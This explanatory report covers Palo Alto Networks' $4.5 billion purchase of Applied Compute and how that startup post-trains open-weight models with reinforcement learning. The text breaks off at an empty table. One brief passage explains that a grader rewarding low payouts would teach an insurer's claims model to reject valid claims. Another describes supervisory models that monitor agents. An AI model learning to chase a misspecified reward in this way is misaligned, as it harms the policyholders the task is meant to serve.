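# Palo Alto Networks' $4.5 billion agreement to buy Applied Compute

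## What did Palo Alto Networks agree to buy?

On 18 November 2026 the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks announced that it had signed an agreement to buy Applied Compute, a startup that trains and runs AI models for other companies. The agreement values the startup at $4.5 billion, which Palo Alto Networks will pay entirely in its own shares. Palo Alto Networks released its results for the quarter to 31 October in the same minute, just after the New York stock market closed, and its chairman and chief executive, Nikesh Arora, spent part of that day's call with analysts explaining the purchase. The Wall Street Journal had broken the news a few minutes before the announcement, according to *Palo Alto Networks buys AI startup Applied Compute for $4.5bn in stock* (Dina, 2026). Arora told the newspaper that the deal meant "venturing outside of cybersecurity".

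Palo Alto Networks, based in Santa Clara, California, sells security products to more than 70,000 customers. Its oldest business is network security, mainly firewalls, which inspect the traffic entering and leaving a customer's network and block what looks hostile. Its cloud security products look for weaknesses and intrusions on the computers that customers rent from providers such as Amazon. Its identity security products control who may log in to which system and what they may do there. The company expanded its identity security business earlier in 2026 by buying CyberArk for $25 billion, and now runs it under the name Idira. Its newest line is AI security, where the main product, Prisma AIRS, protects the AI models and applications that customers use. Prisma AIRS passed 1,000 customers within five quarters of its launch, Alspach reported in *5 Takeaways On Palo Alto Networks’ $4.5B Acquisition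 Deal, AI Growth* (2026).

Applied Compute takes AI models that anyone can download, trains them further for a customer's own work, and runs the resulting models. Unlike CyberArk, which Palo Alto Networks bought earlier, it is not a security company. Three former OpenAI researchers, Yash Patil, Rhythm Garg and Linden Li, founded it in 2025. Its customers include Microsoft and the delivery company DoorDash, according to Riley (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks bets $4.5B on AI startup Applied Compute*. Earlier in November, the startup had raised $350 million at a valuation of $3.25 billion, compared with the $4.5 billion Palo Alto Networks then agreed to pay. It also reported that its run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had reached $100 million.

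### The basic terms, with an insurer as the example

Suppose an insurer wants AI to help it settle household claims. It has twenty years of claims files, each with the policy, the customer's letters, the adjuster's notes and the final decision.

A language model is, in effect, a very large formula. The computer turns text into numbers and combines them with billions of stored numbers, called weights, to calculate a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model behaves, so changing them can change the reply to the same letter from the same policyholder. The weights are stored as data in files. At two bytes each, 100 billion weights take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

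The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so the insurer can download them, alter them and run the model on any computers powerful enough for it. An open-weight model may not be fully open source, because its developer can withhold the training data and code or attach conditions to the licence. The developer of a closed model doesn't publish the weights. The insurer has to send its claims to a service that the developer or a partner runs, and it can change the model only as far as that service allows.

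The developer of a downloaded model trained it on an enormous amount of general text, which probably includes a good deal about insurance law but nothing about how this insurer treats a burst pipe in a house that stood empty all winter. Post-training, which means further training an already trained model to make it better at particular tasks, can supply that knowledge. The simplest kind is imitation, in which the training software takes old claims files and adjusts the model's weights until its output comes close to what the adjuster wrote.

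Reinforcement learning (RL) is a kind of post-training in which the model works through the same claim several times, say eight, and a grader scores each attempt. The grader can be a program, another model or a person, and might check whether the model found the exclusion clause or arrived at the right sum. The training software then adjusts the weights slightly to make what the model did in the better attempts more likely and what it did in the worse ones less likely. The process is repeated with thousands of other claims. The result depends heavily on the grader. If it gives high scores for low payouts, the insurer's model will learn to turn down valid claims.

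Inference means running the trained model to produce answers. Training happens occasionally, but inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model, and suppliers usually bill for it by the token. A token is the unit in which a model handles text, often a piece of a word, and averages about three quarters of a word in English. In a hypothetical case, if each claim takes 15,000 tokens to process and the insurer handles 2,000 claims a day, it uses 30 million tokens a day. At $2 per million tokens, that costs $60 a day, or about $22,000 a year. A supplier that runs the insurer's model as well as training it is therefore paid for every claim, in addition to the training project. Arora was referring to this business when he told analysts, in Alspach's account, that the purchase would help his company "get in the token flow".

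The bill grows quickly once the insurer moves from single answers to agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. The insurer's claims agent might open the file, look up the policy, check the weather records for the night of the storm, write to the customer and order the payment. A model on its own only produces text. Software called the harness gives it tools, instructions and memory, and turns its output into actions. If the harness feeds the whole file back into the model at each of twenty steps, the $60 a day could become $1,200.

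One safeguard against an agent ordering wrong payments is a supervisory model, which is trained to monitor another AI system and flag or stop unwanted behaviour. At the insurer, it might hold back a payment to a bank account not listed in the claims file. Palo Alto Networks wants to train such models together with the ones they monitor, which is a large part of why it is buying a training company.

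The insurer could send routine claims to its own post-trained model, which may be cheaper to run, and keep a closed model for the rare claim that is heading for court. The software that chooses a model for each request is called a model router, and Applied Compute sells one called Shift-1. Hybrid enterprise AI means that a company uses both open-weight and closed models, and Palo Alto Networks is betting that most large companies will eventually do this.

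The last term, "sovereign environment", describes where the models run. It means computing that a given company or country controls, separate from the public cloud, where many companies rent computing in shared data centres. An insurer might need one because its regulator wants medical records to stay inside the country. The insurer can install an open-weight model there itself, if the licence allows it, but can run a closed model there only if the developer agrees.

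### Plans for the platform, the customers and the staff

Dina reports that Palo Alto Networks plans to sell Applied Compute's platform to its own customers, while Applied Compute keeps serving its existing customers. The insurer in the example may well have a Palo Alto Networks firewall. After the deal closes, the salesperson who renews that contract could also offer to train a claims model and run it in the public cloud or a sovereign environment, with the security products already in place around it. HWSW's *4,5 milliárd dollárért vesz AI-céget a Palo Alto* (2026) describes the purchase as a bet that models, the infrastructure for running them and security, now separate kinds of product, will soon be layers of one platform.

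Palo Alto Networks' customer list is the obvious attraction for a startup as young as Applied Compute, but it is unclear how well a security sales force can sell model training. A firewall is a fairly standard product that a customer's security department can usually choose without much help from the rest of the company. To train a claims model, the supplier needs the insurer's files. It also needs claims staff to explain what a good decision looks like, because it can't build a grader without that information.

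Palo Alto Networks may also need to take care to keep Applied Compute's current customers. One of them, Microsoft, is a large seller of security software and competes with Palo Alto Networks in several of its main fields, so it would be buying from a competitor once the deal closes. Large technology companies often buy from competitors, so the relationship need not end, but the startup did not have this problem while it was independent.

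Applied Compute's research team is to join Palo Alto Networks, where it will also work on the buyer's own security products. Alspach reports that, according to Arora on the call, Palo Alto Networks had set out to train its own AI models and evaluated nine providers that might help. It ranked Applied Compute first and decided to buy the company. The purchase therefore gives Palo Alto Networks an in-house team to help train its models, as well as a platform to sell.

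Patil, Applied Compute's chief executive and co-founder, will become co-chief AI officer of Palo Alto Networks after closing. He will help lead AI at a much larger company just as his own platform goes on sale to that company's customers. His researchers will also have to split their time between supporting existing customers, extending the platform to many new ones, and improving Palo Alto Networks' own products. People who can do this work are scarce, so how the company divides their time will be a good indication of whether it mainly wanted the platform or the team.

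### What remains before closing

Palo Alto Networks has signed a binding agreement to buy Applied Compute but does not yet own it. The startup's owners will receive Palo Alto Networks shares when the deal closes, which requires antitrust clearance in the United States, according to secwatch.observer's *Palo Alto Networks Q1 FY27 revenue $3.44B (+39%), raises FY27 guide* (2026), an automatically generated summary of the company's filing with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission.

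The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, or HSR, requires the parties to a large acquisition to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice and then wait, normally for 30 days, before completing it. Either agency can demand more documents, which extends the wait until the companies have supplied them and a further period has passed. The agencies most often object to a merger because it joins two competitors. Palo Alto Networks and Applied Compute hardly compete, so a long review seems unlikely, though the agencies can also consider whether a deal would harm competition in some other way.

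Palo Alto Networks expects to close the deal in the third quarter of its fiscal 2027, which runs from 1 February to 30 April 2027. A slow review could delay the closing beyond that quarter.

The deal had not closed as of early December 2026, so Patil still ran Applied Compute and his researchers still worked for it. The companies can plan how they will combine, but American antitrust law bars Palo Alto Networks from taking control of the startup's business during the HSR waiting period.

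## Where did Applied Compute come from, and what does it sell?

Yash Patil, Rhythm Garg and Linden Li founded Applied Compute in May 2025, as Palazzolo and Mascarenhas (2025) reported in *Ex-OpenAI Trio in Funding Talks at $500 Million Valuation*. Konrad (2025), in *Scoop*, described them that June as recent Stanford students who had worked on separate technical projects at OpenAI. Patil, who dropped out of Stanford and spent two years at OpenAI, was 23 when The Generalist interviewed him in 2026 for *No one is data ready. Absolutely no one is data ready*.

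The founders did complementary work at OpenAI. In Applied Compute's launch announcement, *It's time to get specific* (2025), the founders describe Patil as a key member of the team behind Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. Garg was a core contributor to o1, a model that learned through RL to reason at length before answering. Li worked on the computing systems that OpenAI used for RL training. At Applied Compute, Garg is chief technology officer and Li is chief architect, according to AI Engineer's company profile, *Applied Compute*.

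OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was trained with reinforcement learning (RL) and was much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming, where a program can often check whether an answer is right. Applied Compute is betting that RL can also teach models the ordinary work of companies. This is harder because there is usually no answer key, and much of what counts as good work is known only to experienced staff.

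The founders call their product "Specific Intelligence", meaning models and agents trained on one company's data to do that company's work. They compare it to hiring, where a company wants a clever person who also knows the field and will learn how the company works. The insurer from the earlier example could rent the same closed model as all its competitors, but none of them has its twenty years of claims files.

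General models keep improving, so the insurer might spend months training a claims model, only for the next general model to settle claims better with a page of instructions. The founders' answer to this problem has changed. At launch, they presented the custom agents themselves as the advantage, because their owners would not have to wait for the next public release. By August 2026, Applied Compute (2026) was telling customers that no single model would stay ahead for long, and that they should build a "model factory", a repeatable process for turning their data into better models. When a stronger open-weight model came out, the insurer would train it on the same claims with the same graders. This is a better answer, though it also means that the insurer has to keep paying for training.

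Patil also argues that cost, more than capability, is now the main reason companies turn to custom models, according to The Generalist. If he is right, the insurer's model only has to settle claims about as well as the best closed model, for less money.

### From embedded engineers to a cloud service

When Applied Compute launched in October 2025, it mainly sold a service. Its engineers worked alongside each customer's staff, using training software the startup had built for itself. The customer received what the founders called an "agent workforce", a group of agents that do parts of a company's work and report to its employees. The founders said they could build and test such agents in days instead of months, but published no measurements to support this.

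According to SiliconANGLE's *Former OpenAI researchers launch Applied Compute with $80M in funding* (2025), a job advertisement indicated that Applied Compute was training models on several thousand graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing.

In April 2026 the founders put ownership at the centre of their pitch in *The Advantage You Own*. They had promised at launch that customers would own their agents. Now they added that everything would run inside the customer's own secure environment, and that decisions made there would feed back into training. They compared the leading general models to "brilliant strangers" who have never seen how the business works.

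In the interview, Patil called this "own or be owned". A company that runs important work on somebody else's model depends on the developer, which can raise the price, change how the model behaves or withdraw it. An insurer with its own copy of an open-weight model largely avoids these risks.

On 25 August 2026, the startup announced the Applied Compute Agent Cloud, or AC2, the platform its own researchers had been using to build models for customers. Customers' engineers could now use it themselves. AC2 opened as a private beta, a trial version that customers have to request access to.

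This change matters for Palo Alto Networks' plan to sell the platform to its own customers. If just 1% of its 70,000 customers wanted a custom model, that would be 700 projects. Applied Compute could not send researchers to all of them without becoming a very large consulting firm. A self-service platform could reach that many customers, but Applied Compute's was less than three months old as a product in November 2026.

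### Embedded researchers or self-service

A company can therefore buy from Applied Compute in two ways, which differ mainly in who does the work. If the insurer chose embedded researchers, Applied Compute's people would build the graders with its adjusters, train the model and connect the finished agent to the claims system. The insurer would also have to give them access to its computers.

With AC2, the insurer's own AI team would do most of this. It would choose an open-weight model, prepare the claims data and write the graders, and it could bring its own harness. Applied Compute would provide the computing power and the training software, which it says a team can start using with a few dozen lines of code. It would also provide Ari, an AI agent that reads the model's attempts, looks for the causes of failures and suggests better data for the next experiment.

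The two services also run in different places. Under Applied Compute's April promise, an embedded project stays inside the customer's secure environment. Few insurers own enough GPUs to train a large model, so that environment would often be part of a public cloud that the insurer rents and controls. AC2 is a cloud service that Applied Compute operates, and it reserves computing capacity for each customer's finished model. An insurer that can't let medical records leave its own systems would probably have to choose the embedded service for now. Palo Alto Networks' plan to offer the platform in sovereign environments could remove that obstacle.

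In an embedded project, the customer owns the trained model and so keeps the weights. Ownership is less clear with AC2. When Applied Compute announced it, the company referred to "your checkpoint", meaning the saved weights from a customer's training run, but did not explain whether the customer can download them and run the model elsewhere. The insurer should settle this before it signs, because if it owns the model but can use it only on AC2, it would be almost as dependent on its supplier as it would be with a closed model.

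An insurer that has the weights could leave Applied Compute and still run the model as it is. To keep improving the model, it would also need the graders, the harness, the training data and somebody who knows how they fit together. After an embedded project, some of that knowledge leaves with Applied Compute's engineers unless the insurer's staff have learned it from them.

Patil says that "absolutely no one is data ready", and this is probably a bigger obstacle for self-service than the code. An insurer's twenty years of claims files, for example, are flawed training material because some of the decisions were wrong, others followed rules that the insurer has since dropped, and many files record what the adjuster paid but not why. Embedded researchers can help sort this out. An AC2 customer has to do it alone or with help from Ari, which can find patterns in failed attempts but can't account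 for the insurer's 2019 change in flood policy unless someone has written it down.

The startup earns money from consulting fees and computing charges, according to AI Engineer. A shift towards AC2 would make the business easier to expand, because computing charges can grow without many more staff, whereas consulting fees grow with the number of researchers it can send out.

### The customers

Applied Compute named three customers at launch: DoorDash, which used the company for a model that helps bring new merchants onto its delivery service; Cognition, which makes an AI programming assistant; and Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data. By August 2026 its customers also included Microsoft, the chip designer Nvidia and Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers. Others were Shopify, which provides software for online shops; Clay, which makes software for sales teams; and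 Decagon, which builds customer-service agents.

The list is impressive for a company about eighteen months old. Several of these customers sell AI products and employ people who could judge the quality of the training. But all nine are technology companies, with no banks, insurers, hospitals or government departments among them. The founders wrote in April that they had worked with companies across the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, so they may well have more traditional customers they haven't named. The public list is still weak evidence that a company without an AI team could use AC2.

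The list also doesn't show how much each customer buys from Applied Compute, which could be anything from a small experiment to most of the customer's AI work. At least four of the nine have also used a rival that runs open-weight models for other companies. Fortune (2025) named Clay among Baseten's customers, and Fireworks (2026) presented Shopify as a customer in July 2026. Sacra's *Together AI* lists Cognition and Decagon as customers of Together AI. A company might train a model with one supplier and run it with another, or try several at once.

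Two of the customers also have a financial interest in the startup. Riley reports that Nvidia and Shopify's venture arm invested in its November 2026 funding round. Customers commonly invest in their suppliers in the AI industry, and an investor may know the product better than most buyers. But an investor also gains when the startup's revenue rises, so its purchases are slightly weaker evidence of demand than those of a customer with no stake.

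### The $100 million run rate

When Applied Compute announced its $100 million run rate in early November 2026, it also said 40% of its customers used it for both training and inference. Its number of enterprise customers had doubled since its previous fundraising in April, it said, and its team had tripled since January.

The run rate is an annualized figure, not a year's actual sales. Companies calculate it in different ways, often by multiplying the latest month's revenue by 12. PYMNTS's *Inference Firm Baseten Eyes Funding Round at $11 Billion Valuation* defines Baseten's run rate this way. If Applied Compute does the same, its $100 million run rate means it took in about $8.3 million in one month.

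Its actual sales for 2026 will be much lower. Open Source For You reported that the startup's annualised revenue in August was about $50 million, or $4.2 million a month. If it had earned that much every month from January to August, which is a generous assumption for a company growing this fast, and monthly revenue had then risen steadily to $8.3 million in October, its total for the ten months would be just under $50 million.

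Doubling in about three months is very fast growth, though from a small base. Fireworks had passed $1 billion in run-rate revenue by July 2026, ten times Applied Compute's figure in November.

Dina calls the $100 million run-rate revenue, while Riley calls it annualised recurring revenue. People often use the terms loosely, but recurring revenue should include only what customers pay regularly, such as a subscription or a continuing inference bill. A run rate can also include one-off work. If the insurer paid $1 million in October for a training project that ended that month, the project would add $12 million to a run rate based on that month's revenue and nothing to recurring revenue. Applied Compute earns part of its income from consulting, so the two figures could differ considerably.

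The share of customers who buy both training and inference, 40%, gives some idea of how much of the revenue is likely to last, because inference bills continue after training ends. The other 60% buy only one of the two. Some of them may train a model with Applied Compute and run it elsewhere. The company attracts customers by promising that they will own their model's weights, which also makes it easier for them to move their inference to a rival.

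The startup gave no starting numbers for its customers or its team, so "twice as many" could mean a rise from 10 to 20 or from 100 to 200. The growth figures still suggest that the average customer is spending more, because the number of enterprise customers took about seven months to double, while revenue doubled in the last three of those months. Existing customers may have moved from trials to daily use, or one or two very large contracts may account for most of the increase.

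Applied Compute is private and has published no audited accounts, so outsiders can't tell which it was. Palo Alto Networks presumably examined the books before signing but has not made them public. If a single customer paid $3 million of the $8.3 million a month, losing that customer would cut the annual run rate to about $64 million.

The startup has not published its profit margins, and its costs are probably high. Renting 3,000 GPUs all year at an assumed $2 an hour each would cost about $53 million, excluding researchers' pay. Some of that computing would serve customers directly and some would go to research, and the profitability of each new contract depends heavily on the split.

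## How does Applied Compute train an open-weight model for a customer?

RL pushes a model towards whatever its grader rewards, so Applied Compute's researchers do much of their work before training starts. They have to decide what counts as good work and build an environment where the model can practise it. Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026) gives the fullest account of this process. It describes an agent that the company built with Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers.

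### The test and the starting model

Harvey already had a test, its Legal Agent Benchmark, with more than 1,250 tasks from 24 areas of law. Each task has source documents, instructions and a list of yes-or-no criteria, about 60 on average. An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion, so an agent with a 98% chance of meeting each of 60 criteria, independently of the others, would pass only about 30% of its tasks. Applied Compute therefore also tracked the share of individual criteria that the agent met. It kept 180 tasks out of training and used them for testing, because a model can memorise tasks it has practised.

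DoorDash had no ready-made benchmark for turning restaurants' menus into online listings. Applied Compute's *Automating Merchant Onboarding at DoorDash* (2026) reports that even DoorDash's experts disagreed about how to structure a messy menu. They agreed much more readily on whether a finished listing was right, so the two companies built their measure around checking finished listings. The insurer from the earlier example could do the same, since its adjusters may disagree about how to write a settlement letter but agree that a particular letter fails to account for an exclusion clause.

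Once there is a test, the researchers can run several open-weight models through it. For Harvey, Applied Compute tested its software and settings on two Chinese models, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.6, before choosing a third, GLM-5.1, which had the best score without training. The choice can also depend on delay and cost. DoorDash set limits on both, and the companies tested several base models against them.

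### Tasks and the harness

A project may need fewer tasks than expected. *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Applied Compute trained a model for professional services work on nearly 2,000 expert-labelled tasks from Mercor, which supplies training data. Mercor had started with fewer than 1,000 tasks and added more because performance was still rising almost in proportion to the amount of data. On this evidence, the insurer would probably gain more from 2,000 claims checked by its best adjusters than from twenty years of unsorted files.

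The training tasks don't have to come from the customer's files, although Applied Compute promotes training on a company's own data. Applied Compute's *Unlocking Real-Time Bug Detection at Cognition* (2026) describes a model that looks for bugs in a programmer's latest changes. Applied Compute and Cognition trained it on changes to public code that had introduced bugs somebody later fixed, and used no code from Cognition's customers.

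Harvey also bars the use of customer data for training. For a second model, which answers lawyers' questions about large sets of documents, the companies collected public contracts, filings and emails, according to Harvey's *Training Frontier Review Table Models With Applied Compute*. They prompted leading AI models to write questions as a lawyer might, had agents work out the answers, and asked human experts to check them.

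Cognition and Harvey mainly contributed knowledge of their products and a definition of good work to these projects. A rival might find those just as hard to copy as old files. Other customers use their own records. Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison says in Applied Compute's *The Best AI is Built, Not Bought* that his company, which sells software for finding security flaws in code, trains models on years of its labelled findings.

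Somebody also has to build a copy of the insurer's payment system for the model to train on, because the insurer can't let a half-trained agent use the real one. Each attempt takes place in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that the software can reset afterwards. Modal (2026), the cloud company that supplies Applied Compute's sandboxes, says they often imitate whole business systems, such as Salesforce or Slack, and that thousands run at once.

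If the copy differs from the real system, the agent may learn habits that fail in use. Applied Compute therefore lets customers train a model in the harness they already run. In the Cognition project, early testers found that the agent kept reporting bugs it could have ruled out by looking up a variable's definition, but it had no convenient tool for this. The companies added one to both the product and the training copy, then trained the model again.

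A better harness can improve a model's results without training. For Harvey, the researchers limited how much text each tool could return, repaired broken tool calls and reminded the model to produce the document it had been asked for. Almost all the models they tested improved, but GLM-5.1 gained little until training taught it to use the tools well. A customer should still try these cheap changes first, since they may make training unnecessary.

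### Writing the grader

RL produces far more attempts than people can mark, so programs or other AI models usually grade them. To find an affordable grader for Harvey's benchmark, Applied Compute had two of the strongest closed models then available, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, mark more than 2,500 criteria. The two models agreed on over 95% of the criteria. The researchers treated these agreed marks as correct and compared cheaper models' marks with them. GPT-5 Mini gave the same mark more than 97% of the time, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did so only 82% of the time. Having GPT-5 Mini mark 16 criteria per request cost about one-fortieth as much as the original set-up, though the researchers used groups of four for the reported tests.

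If two models make the same mistake about antitrust law, they can agree with each other and the supposedly correct marks will contain that mistake. DoorDash and Applied Compute had a firmer basis, because they adjusted their grader until it matched human reviewers. Using a closed grader such as GPT-5 Mini also means sending it the work to be marked. An insurer that can't send claims outside its own systems would need an open-weight grader, even if the model in training stayed on those systems.

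Graders often have to combine several aims into one score. Harvey's document model must give a correct answer in the right format and cite the sentences that support it. Its score is:

score = base × (0.7 + 0.3 × recall × precision)

The base is the lower of the marks for correctness and format, so a wrong answer scores zero however well the model cites its sources. Recall is the share of the necessary evidence that the model cited, and precision is the share of its citations that support the answer. Suppose a correct answer cites all the necessary sentences and an equal number of irrelevant ones. Recall is 1 and precision is 0.5, so their product is 0.5 and the answer scores 0.85. With the F1 score, a common way of averaging recall and precision, the 0.5 would become 0.67 and the answer would score 0.90. Harvey chose the product because it penalizes irrelevant citations more.

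Cognition had a different problem. It judged its bug finder by average precision and recall over many attempts, but RL requires a score for each attempt, and averaging scores that combine precision and recall can give a different result from combining the averages. For example, if one attempt finds one of five bugs with no false alarms, and another finds the only bug but raises four false alarms, each has an F1 score of 0.33. Their average precision and recall are both 0.6, which gives an F1 score of 0.6.

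The researchers replaced the curved formula with a straight-line approximation around the model's starting performance. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting score as recall plus half of precision. Recall therefore had twice the weight of precision, even though Cognition wanted to favour precision after testers complained of false alarms. This is probably because of the model's starting performance. Cognition's formula yields these weights if recall began at about 35% of precision, which would have left much more to gain from finding extra bugs.

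Speed also mattered, because in 60% of the 538 uses recorded in an internal trial, the programmer had moved on to something else within ten seconds. Applied Compute first trained the model for accuracy alone and then, in a shorter phase, subtracted points for slow answers. When the company trained for both from the start, the model tended to become very fast but miss real bugs.

### Learning from a group of attempts

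For each task, the model makes a group of attempts. The training software compares the score of each attempt with those of the others in its group:

advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. Suppose the insurer's model tries the same claim eight times, and the grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If two attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each pass then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.58. The advantage determines how strongly the software reinforces or discourages each attempt.

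If only one of the eight attempts passes, its advantage rises to +2.65. *Speeding up RL with high-leverage samples* (Goel and Li, 2026) says that the model also learns the most from rare successes. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. The useful claims are therefore the ones the model settles correctly only some of the time, and these change as it improves.

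The method is crude because every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the claims agent checks an irrelevant weather report before arriving at the right payment, the training software also reinforces that step. Such accidents mostly cancel out over thousands of attempts, and the need for so many attempts is one reason RL takes so much computing.

This way of comparing attempts comes from an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *Predicting and Controlling Staleness in Fully Asynchronous RL Training* (Dong, Goel and Yu, 2026) assumes GRPO in its analysis of the kind of training system Applied Compute uses, and reports test runs that used it. In its accounts of the DoorDash, Cognition and Harvey projects, Applied Compute mentions RL but doesn't name an algorithm.

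### Asynchronous training

Attempts vary greatly in length. In the simplest arrangement, all the GPUs generate attempts, wait for the last one to finish and then switch to training. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Garg and Li, 2025) measured the time this wastes on 40 arithmetic problems with 32 attempts at each. About 99% of the 1,280 attempts finished within 40 seconds. The last 13 or so took another 80 seconds, so the GPUs were mostly idle for two thirds of the time.

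Asynchronous RL splits the GPUs into two pools. One generates attempts continuously and puts the finished ones in a queue. The other takes batches from the queue, adjusts the weights and sends the new version back to the generating pool. Garg and Li favour a method called PipelineRL, in which the new weights can arrive partway through an attempt, so one version of the insurer's model might begin a letter and the next version finish it.

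By the time the training pool reaches an attempt, the weights that produced it may be several versions old. Researchers call this lag staleness. The attempt shows how an older model behaved, while the software is adjusting a newer one. Importance weighting corrects for the difference by multiplying each token's influence on the training by a ratio:

importance ratio = token's probability under the current weights ÷ its probability under the weights that produced it

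If a token had a probability of 0.2 under the old weights and has 0.3 under the current ones, it counts 1.5 times as much. The correction becomes erratic as the old and current weights diverge. A ratio of 1.05 on each of 100 tokens multiplies to about 130, so one attempt could outweigh the rest of its batch. Training systems therefore usually cap the ratios and limit how outdated the weights behind an attempt can be.

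*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposed separating generation from training for language models before Applied Compute existed. AReaL, a system that Fu and colleagues published in 2025, interrupts unfinished attempts when new weights arrive, continues them with those weights, and limits their staleness. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model published the same year, on GPUs around the world. Sending new weights to all of them took so long that training had to accept attempts from older versions of the model.

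Asynchronous RL has since become common. *A-3PO*, a paper by Li, Wu and Shen, builds on AReaL and replaces one of the calculations that stabilize training on stale attempts with an approximation that takes less compute. Nvidia used asynchronous RL to train its Nemotron 3.5 Lightning model. The AI search company Perplexity can copy a trillion-parameter model from its training computers to its generating computers in under two seconds, according to Nvidia's figures in IT Brief New Zealand. Because others also use the basic method, Applied Compute's advantage would have to come from running it better.

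Applied Compute's published research is largely about planning a training run before paying for it. Garg and Li said in a talk that the company needed to deliver models within days and give customers dependable dates. Their simulation suggested that a well-balanced asynchronous system would be about 60% faster than a synchronous one. SemiAnalysis' *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, an article inspired by the talk, also found that efficiency depends on matching the speeds of the two pools.

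Dong and colleagues later worked out a formula for the average staleness. When generation is slower than training, it is:

average staleness = C × M ÷ B + ρ

C is the number of attempts in progress at once, and B is the number in each training batch. M is the length of the longest attempt in a group divided by the average length, and ρ is the speed of generation divided by the speed of training. For a test run with C = 120, B = 240, M = 1.42 and ρ = 0.63, the formula predicts a staleness of 1.34 versions, and the researchers measured 1.26. In another comparison, halving the number of attempts in progress reduced staleness by 39% but made each training step take 29% longer.

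They also found that throwing away any attempt that is too stale skews training toward short attempts, because long ones take longest to generate and are the most likely to be thrown away. In one test with very uneven lengths, attempts averaged 1,354 tokens, but those kept for training averaged only 897. The insurer's model would learn mostly from short, simple claims. Dong and colleagues prefer to limit the size of the queue and drop the groups that have waited longest, which left the average length almost unchanged. Their real training runs used a small model on mathematics problems, so the formula may be less accurate for agents that work for hours.

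### Tasks that span several conversations

A long task may not fit into one conversation. In Harvey's benchmark, about 10% of the untrained GLM-5.1's attempts reached the limit on how much text the model could handle at once. Applied Compute's harness deals with this by compaction. When a conversation reaches 131,072 tokens, the harness has the same model summarise the work so far and starts a new conversation from the summary, up to four times per attempt. Other harnesses let an agent start sub-agents, which do part of the job in separate conversations.

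*Scaling RL training in the age of multi-agent systems* (Feng, 2026) explains how AC2 trains a model on a whole task, whereas traditional RL software is designed for one conversation with one score. AC2 records all the conversations in an attempt, gives each the same score, and weights them by the number of tokens the model wrote. If the claims agent writes 6,000 tokens before compaction, 1,000 in the summary and 3,000 afterwards, these parts count for 60%, 10% and 30% of the attempt. The model is therefore also trained to write summaries that help it finish the task.

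Because the agents share a score, it is harder to tell how much each one contributed to the result. A sub-agent may find the right policy clause and still receive a negative advantage because the main agent didn't use it. Running more attempts should average out these errors, but each attempt takes more compute when it involves several agents.

### Changing all the weights or a few

RL can adjust every weight in a model, or leave them unchanged and train a small set of added weights. Applied Compute offers full-parameter training, which adjusts every weight, and says in *Build your model factory* that it can do this for models with several trillion parameters.

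The best-known cheaper method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model stores its weights in large tables, and a table of 4,096 by 4,096 holds 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves that table unchanged and trains two thin tables, perhaps 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. Multiplying them produces a correction the same shape as the original, but the two tables contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many.

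Freezing the model's weights and training only the added tables, called an adapter, saves a lot of memory. A common method of full training needs about 16 bytes for each weight, because the software has to store the weight, its latest adjustment and some running averages. The version of GLM that Applied Compute trained with Mercor's data has 355 billion weights, so full training by this method would need about 5.7 terabytes. A frozen copy at two bytes per weight needs 0.7 terabytes, plus a little for the adapter. Adapters can also make a model cheaper to run, because several customers can share the same frozen model.

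Full training has more room to store new knowledge, but this may matter little in RL. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA could match full training in RL even with extremely thin tables. The paper argued that one score per attempt contains so little information that a small adapter can hold what the model learns. Applied Compute's accounts of its projects don't compare the two methods, so an insurer should ask for a comparison on its own claims before paying more for full training.

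### Self-distillation

RL can't get started on a task that the model never does correctly. This might happen with an insurer's private document format, which no public model has seen. Training the model to imitate good examples can teach it the format, but can also damage what it already knew.

Distillation, in which one model learns from another's probabilities, gives more detailed feedback. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes a version in which the student model writes an answer and a stronger teacher model grades every token. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) used the same model as both student and teacher, but gave the teacher extra information, such as the correct answer.

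*Productionizing self-distillation methods* (Sallade and Scharfstein, 2026) gives the example of an airline's AI agent. A customer provides a user ID and asks the agent to cancel all upcoming flights, but the agent tries to look up a reservation without a reservation number. The researchers insert a description of the lookup tool just before the mistake. With this hint, the same model assigns a higher probability to asking the customer for the missing information. The software then adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to ask without the hint.

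At each position in the answer, the software measures the difference between student and teacher:

difference = sum over possible tokens of p(student) × log[p(student) ÷ p(teacher)]

Suppose there are only two options, "call" and "ask". The student gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the teacher gives 0.2 and 0.8. The difference is about 0.83, and it falls to zero as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's.

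The teacher's wording also differs from the student's in ways that don't matter for the task. It might begin with "I" where the student wrote "My", and training on this would only add noise. *Bringing Capabilities in Distribution via Relevance-Masked Self-Distillation* (Feng and Vaid, 2026) presents Applied Compute's own remedy, RMSD. The software first picks the 20 positions where student and teacher differ most. Another AI model then chooses up to five that matter for the task, and the software trains the student only on those.

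Feng and Vaid tested RMSD by teaching a small model, Qwen3-4B, to misspell "pineapple" as "pinapple", which it never did before training. They also checked whether the model started mentioning pineapple in unrelated answers and whether it could still solve school math problems.

| Method | Used only the misspelling | Kept it out of unrelated answers | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
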